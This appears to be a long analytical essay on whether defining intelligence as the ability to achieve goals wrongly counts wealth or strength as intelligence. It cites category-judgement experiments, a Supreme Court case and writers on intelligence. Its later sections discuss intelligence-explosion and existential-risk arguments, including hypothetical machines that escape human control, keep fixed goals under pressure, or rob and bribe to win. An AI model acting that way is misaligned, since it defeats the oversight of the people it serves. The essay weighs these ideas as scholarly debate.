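People can accept a general statement and still reject something that follows from it. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, gave 20 students descriptions of 80 objects. The students judged whether each object belonged to a narrow group, such as chairs or lamps, and later whether it was furniture. They also judged whether chairs, lamps and the other groups were furniture. All 20 agreed that chairs are furniture, but ten of them said that a car seat is a chair and not furniture, while eight said it is both.

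A second experiment, with 22 other students, used 121 objects and categories such as pets, tools and sports. The table gives one result from the first experiment and four from the second.

| General statement | Students who accepted it | Object | In the narrow group only | In both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs are furniture | 20 | A car seat | 10 | 8 |
| Clocks are furniture | 15 | Big Ben | 14 | 0 |
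| Mirrors are furniture | 15 | A car's wing mirror | 15 | 0 |
| Birds are pets | 17 | A vulture | 17 | 0 |
| Dogs are pets | 22 | A husky in a sled team | 12 | 10 |

Across both experiments, students who had accepted the general statement and put an object in the narrow group still kept it out of the broad group about a third of the time. We can't infer from this how common the pattern is in ordinary life, because Hampton chose objects that he expected to produce it.

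Aird predicts the same pattern. Readers will accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the students accepted that chairs are furniture. They will also accept that a billion dollars increases this ability, as the students accepted that a car seat is a chair. But they will deny that the money makes anyone more intelligent.

The second experiment also tested whether counterexamples make people give up a general statement. After judging all the objects, the students rated the general statements again without looking back at their earlier answers. They were as confident as before that birds are pets, even though they had just said that a vulture is a bird and not a pet. This fits Aird's view that readers don't notice the conflict, but the students may instead have noticed it and not minded.

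Hampton thinks the students had no reason to mind the exceptions. On his interpretation, people understand "a chair is furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture, and a few exceptions don't make that false. He expects most of the students would have said no if someone had reminded them of the exceptions and asked whether all chairs are furniture.

Legg and Hutter offer their sentence as a definition, so it's meant to hold in every case. Readers may still take it as a rough generalisation, that intelligent agents tend to achieve their goals in many settings. If they do, they won't count the billion dollars as intelligence, but they also won't have adopted the definition.

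Another possible explanation is that the students used some words in two senses. A car headlight is a lamp, but perhaps not in the sense in which lamps are furniture. If so, the students who didn't give the odd pair of answers should have kept to one sense and said that the headlight is neither a lamp nor furniture. Hampton counted these students' answers for the 44 objects on which opinion was most divided. They put the object in neither group 230 times and in both 232 times, so double meanings could explain no more than about half of the objects.

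Double meanings matter more for "intelligence" than for "lamp", because a reader who slips from Legg and Hutter's sense into the everyday one can make the imaginary funder's mistake.

### When people know the exact definition

Hampton's students had no definition to follow, because "chairs are furniture" isn't one. Even numbers are a better test because most adults know exactly what makes a number even. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate how good various examples were of clearly defined categories, such as even number, odd number and female, and of looser ones, such as fruit and sport. People rated some even numbers higher than others, just as they did with fruits. According to Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, people rated 8 a better even number than 34 and were quicker to confirm that 8 is even.

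In the last experiment, Armstrong and her colleagues first asked a new group whether belonging to each category was a matter of degree. Everyone said that a number is either even or not, but they still went on to rate some even numbers above others.

These people agreed that 34 is even, so they hadn't rejected the definition. They seem to have used it to decide whether a number was even, and something else, perhaps familiarity, to decide how good an example it was. *Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* suggests that people asked such a strange question may answer an easier one, such as which number is more common or easier to calculate with. Armstrong and colleagues proposed that a concept can have both a core definition and a separate procedure for recognising examples. A researcher could similarly accept Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence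 but still judge colleagues' intelligence by how fast they talk.

People also make mistakes about which things a definition covers. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the psychologist Gary Lupyan reports that educated adults often deny that scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, are triangles, and that some call 798 an odd number. They make these mistakes even without time pressure, and even when they can state the full definition. The odd digits 7 and 9 in 798 seem to mislead some people who know that only the last digit matters. According to a summary by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Lupyan works, he thinks our brains may not be well equipped for problems that depend purely on rules.

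Aird's argument depends on errors in this direction. People leave out things that the definition covers because they don't look like the usual examples, and someone who becomes a billionaire without becoming cleverer doesn't look like a usual example of increased intelligence.

But people respond differently in the two cases when someone points out the conflict. Anyone who calls 798 odd will presumably take it back after looking at the last digit, and nobody concludes that mathematicians have defined "even" badly. When Aird noticed that Legg and Hutter's definition covers wealth, he blamed the definition, and Patel did the same after the question about Donald Trump. The everyday meaning of "intelligence" has an authority that people's impressions of even numbers lack, which should make readers even less willing to give it up for a definition.

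Presenting a definition in a technical paper may not be enough to make readers apply it strictly. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh asked people to classify things in either a technical or a practical context, and the technical context didn't make them treat categories as any more all-or-none. However, the experiment tested ordinary categories rather than new definitions of old words.

### The featherless biped

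According to an old story, the philosophers of Plato's Academy defined a human as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man, and the philosophers added "with broad nails" to the definition.

In *Similarity Clusters* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the story of Diogenes and the plucked chicken to argue that a definition can be useful even if it covers the wrong things. Humans form a similarity cluster, a group of things that have many characteristics in common. They speak, make complex tools, bleed red blood and die if they drink hemlock, and no dictionary lists everything they share. "Featherless biped" is a hint that helps someone find this group among houses, vases and sandwiches. Once they have found it, they can learn the other characteristics by looking, and they no longer need the hint. They don't mistake the plucked chicken for a human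 because it is so unlike the other featherless bipeds. Yudkowsky remarks that if people reasoned strictly from definitions, the Platonists would have accepted the chicken as a human and asked Diogenes what his point was.

If Legg and Hutter's definition is a hint of this kind, the billion dollars fits its wording but not its intended meaning, just as a plucked chicken fits "featherless biped" as a definition of a human. Readers who already know many intelligent people will recognise what the definition is about and see that a sudden inheritance has little in common with a quick mind. This is probably the best argument that the risk is low, because it explains how readers could avoid the mistake without noticing that the definition is too broad.

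The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about what words refer to. As Laurence and Margolis describe their arguments, people can have a concept while being badly wrong about the things it applies to. People who thought that evil spirits or divine punishment caused smallpox were still thinking about smallpox, since otherwise we couldn't say they were wrong about it. By the same reasoning, someone who sincerely believes that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals might still be thinking about intelligence in the ordinary sense and be wrong about what it is. But Kripke and Putnam mainly discussed names and natural kinds such as gold, and philosophers disagree about how far their arguments extend.

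The smallpox example also shows why this isn't enough to support the low-risk argument. People who blamed smallpox on evil spirits had the right disease in mind, but their theory would have led them to look for the wrong cure. A reader can likewise mean the right thing by "intelligence" and still draw a false conclusion from a bad definition of it.

### When readers have nothing to fall back on

Yudkowsky points out that "featherless biped" can fail as a hint to what "human" means. Someone who first sees a plucked chicken may conclude that "human" means plucked chicken. Yudkowsky would therefore add broad nails to the definition and then point to examples, including a chimpanzee as something that comes close but isn't human.

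Most adults already have a settled idea of what "intelligence" means when it applies to people, but they may not have one when it applies to something else. Aird and Shovelain wanted to compare the intelligence of institutions as well as individuals, and most readers have met far fewer clear examples of an intelligent charity than of an intelligent person. If someone tells them that a charity's intelligence is its ability to achieve its goals, they may see no reason to exclude its bank balance.

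People's existing ideas of a category also give them little guidance on borderline cases. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, then asked them again in another session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about things like bookends and often contradicted their own earlier answers.

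A gift of money is probably clearly outside the category, like the cucumber, while charisma is closer to a borderline case, like the bookends. A definition that includes whatever helps achieve goals could easily sway a reader who isn't sure whether charisma is part of intelligence, because their prior understanding wouldn't rule it out. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since one purpose of a definition is to settle borderline cases.

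A formal procedure also has no prior understanding of a word to correct its definition, unless somebody builds one in. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* describes a hypothetical superintelligent machine whose task is to make humans happy. Its builders could define humans as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails, and happy humans as those who smile and have high levels of certain brain chemicals. A person would take these descriptions as hints, but a machine that followed only the words could satisfy them with things that nobody would call a happy human. Similarly, when a mathematician proves something from a definition, the proof covers everything that fits the definition, including things it wasn't meant to include.

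### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

Readers with the same text and the same training can disagree about whether to follow a definition, as the judges did in the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Bond had tried to poison her husband's mistress by spreading chemicals on the woman's doorknob, and the woman got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a 1998 law implementing an international treaty on chemical weapons. The law defines "chemical weapon" to include toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine.

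All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond, but they disagreed about how to read the law. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that it didn't apply to her. He began the opinion with John Singer Sargent's painting *Gassed*, which shows lines of soldiers blinded by mustard gas. In Yudkowsky's terms, he pointed to the cluster before he considered the definition. He argued that the definition, taken literally, would turn a law about war, assassination and terrorism into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime".

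Justice Scalia called this "result-driven antitextualism", according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. He saw no reason to consult the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when the law defined the term. He thought the law covered what Bond had done and was unconstitutional for that reason.

The majority also had a reason besides the ordinary meaning. The US Constitution leaves most local crime to the states, and the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* reports that Roberts wanted a clear indication from Congress before applying a federal law to it. Scalia thought the broad definition was itself a clear indication, and a post on Marquette Law School's faculty blog takes the same view. So the two sides also disagreed about whether a definition's breadth is good evidence that whoever wrote it meant it to be so broad.

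That question is easier to answer for Legg and Hutter's definition. Their remarks about bacteria and libraries suggest that they didn't mean to include wealth, and readers aren't bound by their wording the way a court is bound by a law. Six justices let ordinary meaning narrow a legal definition, so we can expect most readers to do the same with a definition in a research paper.

But the case counts against the low-risk argument in another way, because the prosecutors noticed what the definition covered and used it. A federal appeals court upheld Bond's conviction before the Supreme Court reversed it. Aird expects readers to overlook an unintended inclusion, which is reasonable if they have nothing to gain from finding it. Prosecutors have something to gain from a broad definition of a crime, and so does anyone who wants to call a rich and successful organisation intelligent.

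## Has the broad reading led anyone astray?

It has, but it has seldom made people count money as intelligence. More often, they define intelligence as success at achieving goals and then mistakenly reason about it as something purely mental. In other cases, people extended the word for their own reasons, and a broad definition merely allowed it.

### The cow at the gate

At least one writer ends up counting physical ability as intelligence. In the personal newsletter post *Intelligence Is How Good You Are At Getting What You Want*, joeybream dismisses mirror tests, arithmetic and tool use as human standards and proposes a simpler test for animals, which is whether they get what they want. Apes and crows do well on this test, and chickens do badly. A cow in a field also does badly, because it can't open the gate or escape the slaughterhouse. Babies don't count as smart either, since they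 can't achieve their goals.

But a cow with hands instead of hooves and the same brain would get through more gates, so by this test it would be more intelligent. The post's example of a clever animal is an octopus that escapes from a sealed tank, but its eight arms and boneless body must help it escape. And babies fail at many things because they can't walk or grip, not just because they can't plan.

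The definition seems to have caused the mistake here, because the post uses it in place of the usual tests. The writer did not fall back on the everyday meaning of "intelligence" or take the hooves into account, so the low-risk argument does not hold for every reader. Still, this is a single post, and it is about animals and babies, for which people have fewer settled examples to rely on. The harm is also limited, because the post later warns against concluding that less intelligent creatures suffer less.

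### Gardner's bodily intelligence

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner defined an intelligence as the ability to solve problems, or create products, that at least one culture values. This definition doesn't restrict intelligence to the mind. Gardner also argued that people have several intelligences, and *The Biointelligence Explosion* lists a "bodily-kinaesthetic" one among them, alongside spatial, linguistic, musical and other kinds.

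Gardner's bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence is skilled control of movement, though the term may suggest physical strength. Dancers and mimes have it, and so do craftsmen who handle tools precisely. A weightlifter who lifts more because his muscles have grown hasn't gained any of it, though one who has improved his technique may have.

Gardner also didn't rely on the definition alone to decide what counts. He had eight criteria, and expected an intelligence to meet most of them:

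- Brain damage can destroy it, or spare it, separately from other abilities.
- Some people, such as prodigies, have it to an exceptional degree.
- It has its own core operations for processing information.
- It develops in a characteristic way, up to an expert level.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Psychological experiments support treating it as separate.
- So do the results of mental tests.
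- People can express it in symbols, such as words or musical notation.

Wealth fails these criteria because a brain injury can't remove it while leaving everything else intact. Physical strength comes closer because it evolved and develops with age, but it isn't a way of processing information.

Critics complain that Gardner's intelligences are really talents, and that his criteria leave too much to personal judgement. He admitted that choosing intelligences was more like an artistic judgement than a scientific assessment. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences. Scores on the more purely cognitive tests, such as the linguistic and spatial ones, were mostly correlated, which suggests a common general ability. The bodily-kinaesthetic tests were less closely related to it. This fits the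 complaint that Gardner was calling a talent an intelligence, though he could reply that a separate intelligence should show this weaker relationship.

The definition probably didn't lead Gardner to this view. In a talk twenty years after the book, he recalled deciding to call the faculties "intelligences" rather than abilities or gifts, and said he was confident that a book called *Seven Talents* would have attracted less attention. He had a list of human faculties when he chose the more prestigious name, and his definition was broad enough to allow it.

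Gardner's theory became very popular with teachers, so it changed the way many people use the word "intelligence". A teacher who accepts the theory agrees that a good dancer is intelligent in one way, but needn't think a child is intelligent for being strong. Surveys that measure only whether teachers accept the theory therefore can't show that they count strength as intelligence.

### Are companies superintelligent?

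Some writers describe companies as superintelligences that already exist. The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that greater-than-human intelligences are all around us, in the form of people who work together using software and vast online stores of knowledge. Vinding discusses this argument in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an extract from his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024). One of Naam's examples is the chip maker Intel, whose teams use computers to design faster chips, which then help them design the next generation.

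Naam questioned whether a self-improving superintelligence would quickly leave humanity behind. He pointed out that Intel and Google improve themselves, but that their growth has slowed as they have got larger.

If Intel received a billion dollars overnight, its intelligence by Naam's description would stay the same until it hired more engineers or bought more computers, because he is talking about people and machines thinking together. But Vinding explains "superintelligence" here as "a super goal achiever", and in that sense the money would help at once. This matters for Naam's conclusion because the slow growth of companies that are good at achieving goals is weak evidence about a machine that thinks far better than any person, unless the two are alike in the ways that affect growth. Using one word for both makes it easy to overlook that condition, so the broad reading can also mislead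 people who are sceptical about superintelligent machines.

Two science fiction writers made better-known comparisons in 2017. Charles Stross, in the talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, called corporations very old, slow AIs. Ted Chiang, in the essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, compared technology companies to an imaginary machine that ruins the world to grow more strawberries. Neither needed a broad definition of intelligence, because they were interested in how single-mindedly companies pursue growth. Chiang also argued that companies lack insight, the capacity to step back and question what they are doing, so he wasn't calling them intelligent just because they succeed.

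Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *Corporations vs. Superintelligences* that a large organisation is much better than a person at some kinds of thinking but not at others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it would have played only about as well as the best player it could find. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each of their moves.

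Yudkowsky's examples distinguish thinking from resources, both of which people had included under the word "superintelligence". Microsoft's money would have helped it achieve many goals in 2010, but the company couldn't have bought a Go player better than all the existing ones.

Yudkowsky had also discussed self-improving companies with the economist Robin Hanson. They considered an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky's intuition was that it would have to be doing something as significant as the invention of animal brains, and that ordinary improvements in tools wouldn't be enough, however much money they made.

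### Why do people rule over lions?

The most serious charge against the broad reading is equivocation, or using a word in two senses within one argument. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), Vinding discusses the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He takes "intelligence" to mean cognitive abilities, and thinks the claim is too simple in that sense. A clever head without arms or legs, he argues, couldn't escape from a lion. Humans took over the world with hands, voices, an upright walk and a brain that can absorb culture, which they used to build tools over many generations.

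But if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, the claim is almost empty. It means only that people get what they want more often than lions do because they are better at getting what they want. The claim sounds both true and informative only if we switch between the two meanings.

Vinding insists that we distinguish cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. He agrees that differences in IQ have important consequences, but he considers cognitive abilities only one part of what lets people achieve their goals, along with things like good looks and an attractive voice. He thinks the world's total economic output is a far better guide than IQ to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals. This is close to Aird's point about the billion dollars, except that the wealth belongs to the whole world.

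Robin Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) criticises a similar line of thought with a parody. Somebody discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and also better at improving the theory. After a few rounds they run the best businesses, win elections or raise an unbeatable army, and soon they own or rule the world. The parody concludes that we had better hope whoever discovers the theory is nice.

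Hanson expects readers to find this silly, because "betterness" is mostly a word for whatever we happen to want, and there is little reason to expect one powerful theory of it. He argues that people who worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine makes itself more and more intelligent, use "intelligence" in much the same way. In his view, an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities but no separate capability called intelligence. Making it smarter in general means improving many of those capabilities, which is usually slow. He allows one exception. If a drug has left someone hardly able to think, removing it will improve many mental abilities at once.

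Hanson's parody includes wealth and sex appeal, but he doesn't claim that the people he criticises count these as intelligence. He says they mean *mental* betterness, which he thinks fits ordinary usage. He objects that they treat a long list of abilities as one quantity that a machine can increase.

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* replies to this by comparing intelligence to physical strength. The body has no single strength substance, yet it makes sense to call one person stronger than another in general, because age weakens all muscles, steroids make all of them grow, and arm muscles resemble leg muscles. A general word can therefore describe something real even if it covers many separate abilities. But this shows only that the abilities tend to go together, not that someone can easily improve them all at once.

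The broad definition also does not commit anyone to treating intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which is almost Legg and Hutter's wording, but denies that it is a unified capacity. A machine could be far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. On this view, Hanson's complaint applies to how some people use the definition rather than to the definition itself.

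### Where the meaning shifts

The reasoning that Hanson and Vinding object to can be set out in five steps. This is a reconstruction, not any one person's wording.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *(success)*
2. Humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. *(success)*
3. Intelligence depends on how well a mind works, so a machine that is good enough at designing software can make itself more intelligent. *(mental ability)*
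4. By doing this repeatedly, the machine becomes far more intelligent than any human. *(mental ability)*
5. It can therefore achieve almost any goal, including taking over the world. *(success)*

The meaning of "intelligence" shifts from success to mental ability between steps 2 and 3, and back between steps 4 and 5. If it means success throughout, step 3 is doubtful, because better software alone doesn't give a machine the factories, electricity or allies that contribute to success. Vinding makes this point about the economy, arguing that even with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy. In his view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

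If "intelligence" means mental ability throughout, steps 3 and 4 are easier to accept, but step 5 doesn't follow without an extra premise, that a mind good enough at thinking can get whatever else it lacks. Someone might defend this premise by pointing out that intelligent people can earn money, make friends and invent tools. That is a serious argument, but it needs evidence about how much thinking alone can achieve. The definition in step 1 hides this need because it makes success part of what "intelligence" means.

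*The intelligence explosion revisited (2018)* avoids the shift by distinguishing "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. The article also argues that people differ more in techne than in intelligence, so machines would probably take a long time to overtake all of us in techne.

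### Can the argument do without the word?

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known careful version of the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has two premises, that there will be AI+ and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The second rests on the statistician I. J. Good's idea that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design one better than itself, and so on.

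Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He measures it by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Taken literally, this measure could count strength as intelligence, since a stronger robot produces different physical outputs. But his argument depends on how well a system designs other systems, which doesn't require physical strength.

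He then replies to readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. The argument can start instead from any capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionally more G again. If each system creates another with 10% more G, then G is almost 11 times as high after 25 generations. If some other ability we care about, such as scientific skill, tends to rise with G, it will rise over those generations too, whether or not anybody calls either of them intelligence.

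This is a good reply to the charge of equivocation because it gives the two meanings separate letters. Step 5 in the reconstruction becomes the claim that H rises with G, which people can examine for each ability. The claim may be plausible for scientific skill, but it needs a separate argument for control of factories or armies.

It doesn't show that such a capacity exists, or that its growth would continue. Suppose the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half as large as the one before. Then G never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level. Thorstad raises an objection of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the idea of an explosion depends on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the problem. A better definition of intelligence wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about growth rates.

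### Two senses of intelligence in the argument for existential risk

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make the charge of equivocation against a different argument, that AI could end the human species. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
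3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a brilliant machine could care about nothing except making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal that someone has already set. They cite Legg and Hutter's sentence as an example of the instrumental sense. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might conclude that making paperclips doesn't justify mass killing. A merely instrumental one couldn't, but they doubt that it would be dangerous in the way the first premise requires, since a program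 can play chess better than any human and know nothing outside the board.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that schemes to win at Go by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent has already considered more than the game itself, as the general does. They ask why the machine would stop there and never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

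Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but doubts that it would often change them. A machine whose goal is making paperclips would judge any other goal, such as protecting ecosystems, by the number of paperclips it would lead to, so it would usually keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but promises 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the new goal. The paperclip maker then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

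He also denies that a more intelligent machine must accept every human moral belief. More intelligence makes it harder to hold false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means better for winning at Go, then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is false for a Go machine, and superior intelligence would help it to see this.

Häggström concedes that this reasoning fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. These claims are contested, and he is sceptical of them, though not certain they are false, so he concludes that the risk remains. He also admits that his defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

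The broad reading plays little part in this dispute. Müller and Cannon quote Legg and Hutter's sentence and take it to be about instrumental reasoning. Häggström also quotes it and describes it as the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. As Aird predicted, they all understood the definition as being about the mind, and none of them noticed, or at least mentioned, that taken literally it also covers wealth and strength. They disagree about whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals, and a definition restricted to mental abilities would not settle that.

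However, the literal reading would make the first premise look stronger than it is. If a machine can achieve almost any goal, and one of its goals is to avoid being controlled, then it is out of human control almost by definition. The only remaining doubt is whether anyone could build it. Showing that engineers could build a machine that reasons better than people isn't enough to show that it could achieve almost any goal.

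Bostrom's use of the word "intelligence" may add to the difficulty. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses three conceptions of intelligence. One is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, and another is a quantity measurable along a single dimension. People who agree about the first may still disagree about the second, as Hanson's post shows.

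### More power on the wrong path

The mistake could also affect practical decisions, such as whom to fund. Aird and Shovelain judge the effect of helping a person or organisation by the recipient's benevolence (how good its values are), intelligence and power. They think making an actor more benevolent is nearly always good. Making it more intelligent is good if its values are good enough, while making it more powerful is good only if its values and plans are both good enough, since power alone doesn't correct a bad plan.

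They illustrate this with a leader on an island whose group needs to reach a forest and avoid a pit of lava. A benevolent leader wants to reach the forest, an intelligent one knows the way, and a powerful one has the charisma, stamina and food to get everybody there. A benevolent leader who confuses the two places will lead the group to the lava.

Suppose a leader has a 30% chance of choosing the right path, and the group has a 50% chance of reaching the end of whichever path the leader chooses. The wrong path ends in the lava. We could give the leader enough supplies to ensure the group reaches the end, or a map that raises the chance of choosing correctly to 80%.

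| | Reaches the forest | Falls into the lava | Stops on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Supplies (power) | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Map (intelligence) | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The supplies double the leader's chance of reaching the forest, which is the leader's goal. Someone who equates intelligence with how often an agent achieves its goals would say that both kinds of help made the leader more intelligent. If they also remember Aird and Shovelain's advice that more intelligence is good for well-meaning leaders, they will approve of the supplies, even though the supplies also double the chance of falling into the lava.

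Counting failures as well as successes shows that the supplies can make the leader do worse. Suppose the formal measure gives a reward of 1 for reaching the forest, 0.5 for stopping on the way and 0 for reaching the lava. The leader's expected reward is then 0.40 without help, 0.30 with the supplies and 0.65 with the map. So this mistake requires both a definition that doesn't separate knowing the way from having the means to travel and a habit of judging ability by successes alone.

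Aird and Shovelain don't report any funder who made this mistake. They also acknowledge that the line between the two isn't sharp, because an organisation can use money to hire analysts who improve its plans. Similarly, the supplies might help if the leader traded them for a map.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, raised a different problem. People tend to use "power" for something flexible that helps with any goal, good or bad, but many resources favour some goals over others. Strict standards for reproducible research give more prestige to scientists who get real results, and make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote false ones. Democracy gives power to people who can win elections but ties them to what voters approve of. A charity evaluator such as GiveWell may gain great influence over donors but couldn't persuade most of them to support a charity that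 had failed in good trials.

Shulman therefore suggested that people who want to do good should give special weight to tools that favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting. In the island example, such a tool is like a cart that runs well only on the road to the forest. Giving the leader this cart adds to the leader's power but makes ending up in the lava less likely, so a funder who had learned to distrust power in general would be wrong to refuse it.

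Aird agreed and said the same is true of intelligence. Knowing which global problems are most important is more useful to someone who wants to help the world than to someone who wants to get rich. He and Shovelain count a belief as intelligence only to the extent that it helps an actor achieve its own goals, so two people who learn the same fact can gain different amounts of intelligence from it. Aird added footnotes about this to the post. A funder therefore has to ask which goals a grant would help with, as well as whether it would pay for better thinking or for more trucks.

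## Which wordings keep wealth and strength out?

Money and muscles are easy to exclude. Any wording that limits intelligence to thinking will do it, provided readers take the limit seriously. It is harder to find a wording that also gives sensible answers about charm, advice and computing power. Seven cases show how the proposals differ. In each one, a single thing about an agent changes overnight and the rest stays the same:

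- Somebody gives it a billion dollars, which it hasn't spent yet.
- Its muscles get stronger.
- It becomes more charismatic.
- It gains powerful friends.
- It memorises the dates of the US presidents.
- It gets a hired analyst who advises it what to do.
- It gets more computing power (a case that mostly concerns machines).

### Counting only the thinking

Legg and Hutter's collection includes a definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), whose *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." This definition treats thinking as one part of that ability and counts only that part, so it excludes wealth and physical strength, which don't compute anything.

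One part's contribution to a score is easy to separate when the parts combine in a simple way. In the earlier example, where two robots differ only in their arms, the program picks the right crate 80% of the time in both, so it contributes equally to both scores. But if the strong robot has time to move every crate in the room, it always gets out no matter how badly its program chooses, and it is no longer clear how much of its success comes from computation.

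Richard Sutton, who studies machines that learn from rewards, uses nearly the same definition with a different adjective. He defines intelligence as the "domain-independent part of the ability to achieve goals". Taken literally, this wording again counts wealth as intelligence, because money is useful in almost any domain. It also excludes knowledge of the presidents' dates, which is useful in very few.

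Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and attributed this definition to Legg. When a reader pointed out that Legg's wording was different and asked whether the change was deliberate, Ngo replied that he had rephrased it slightly for people who don't know the mathematics. The environment in the formal measure includes the goal, so it can fairly be called a "task". It also includes the agent's body, to which the agent only sends instructions. Ngo had noticed the same problem as Aird. He thought that a naive reading of Legg's sentence would make a stronger agent more intelligent, and that the word "cognitive" rules this out.

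The reader also raised a difficulty that "cognitive" doesn't fix. Suppose that in every environment, an agent that thinks a little finds a plan worth 10 points, one that thinks more finds a plan worth −10, and one that thinks the most finds a plan worth 20. If success is the measure, the second agent is less intelligent than the first. Ngo accepted this result because he thought it would arise only with an oddly chosen set of environments or an unusual flaw in thinking. The reader would have preferred a definition that leaves open whether being smarter helps. Being less clever might help an agent, for instance, if it can prove that it isn't clever enough to cheat others and they trust it as a result. Ngo agreed that a definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful than one based on results.

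### Choosing plans and carrying them out

Aird offers a different criterion in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*. Intelligence helps an agent both select or develop plans that fit its values and carry them out, while wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. For example, more knowledge or a billion dollars would help someone reduce the risk of human extinction, but the knowledge is much more likely to make them decide to work on it.

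Wealth affects which plans make sense, since a rich person can found a hospital instead of volunteering in one. But it doesn't help its owner judge whether founding the hospital is a good idea. Aird's wording allows for wealth's effect on plans, because he says only that such resources don't *directly* help much with choosing. The distinction is therefore one of degree, and it works best for things near one end of the scale, such as unspent money.

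In their later post, Aird and Shovelain count as intelligence only "intellectual abilities or empirical beliefs" that help an actor make and execute plans in line with its values. They class non-intellectual abilities and resources as power. This restriction settles some cases that the plan criterion leaves open. For example, a friend in government may help someone choose a plan by telling them which ones are hopeless, but having a friend is not an intellectual ability or a belief.

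### Three recent definitions

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) wanted definitions that psychologists and computer scientists could both use. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]", and for machines they replace the perceptual-cognitive processes with "computational algorithms". They consider Legg and Hutter's definition similar to theirs, but complain that it doesn't require the goals to be new to the agent, refer to maximal capacity or specify what mechanisms produce intelligent behaviour.

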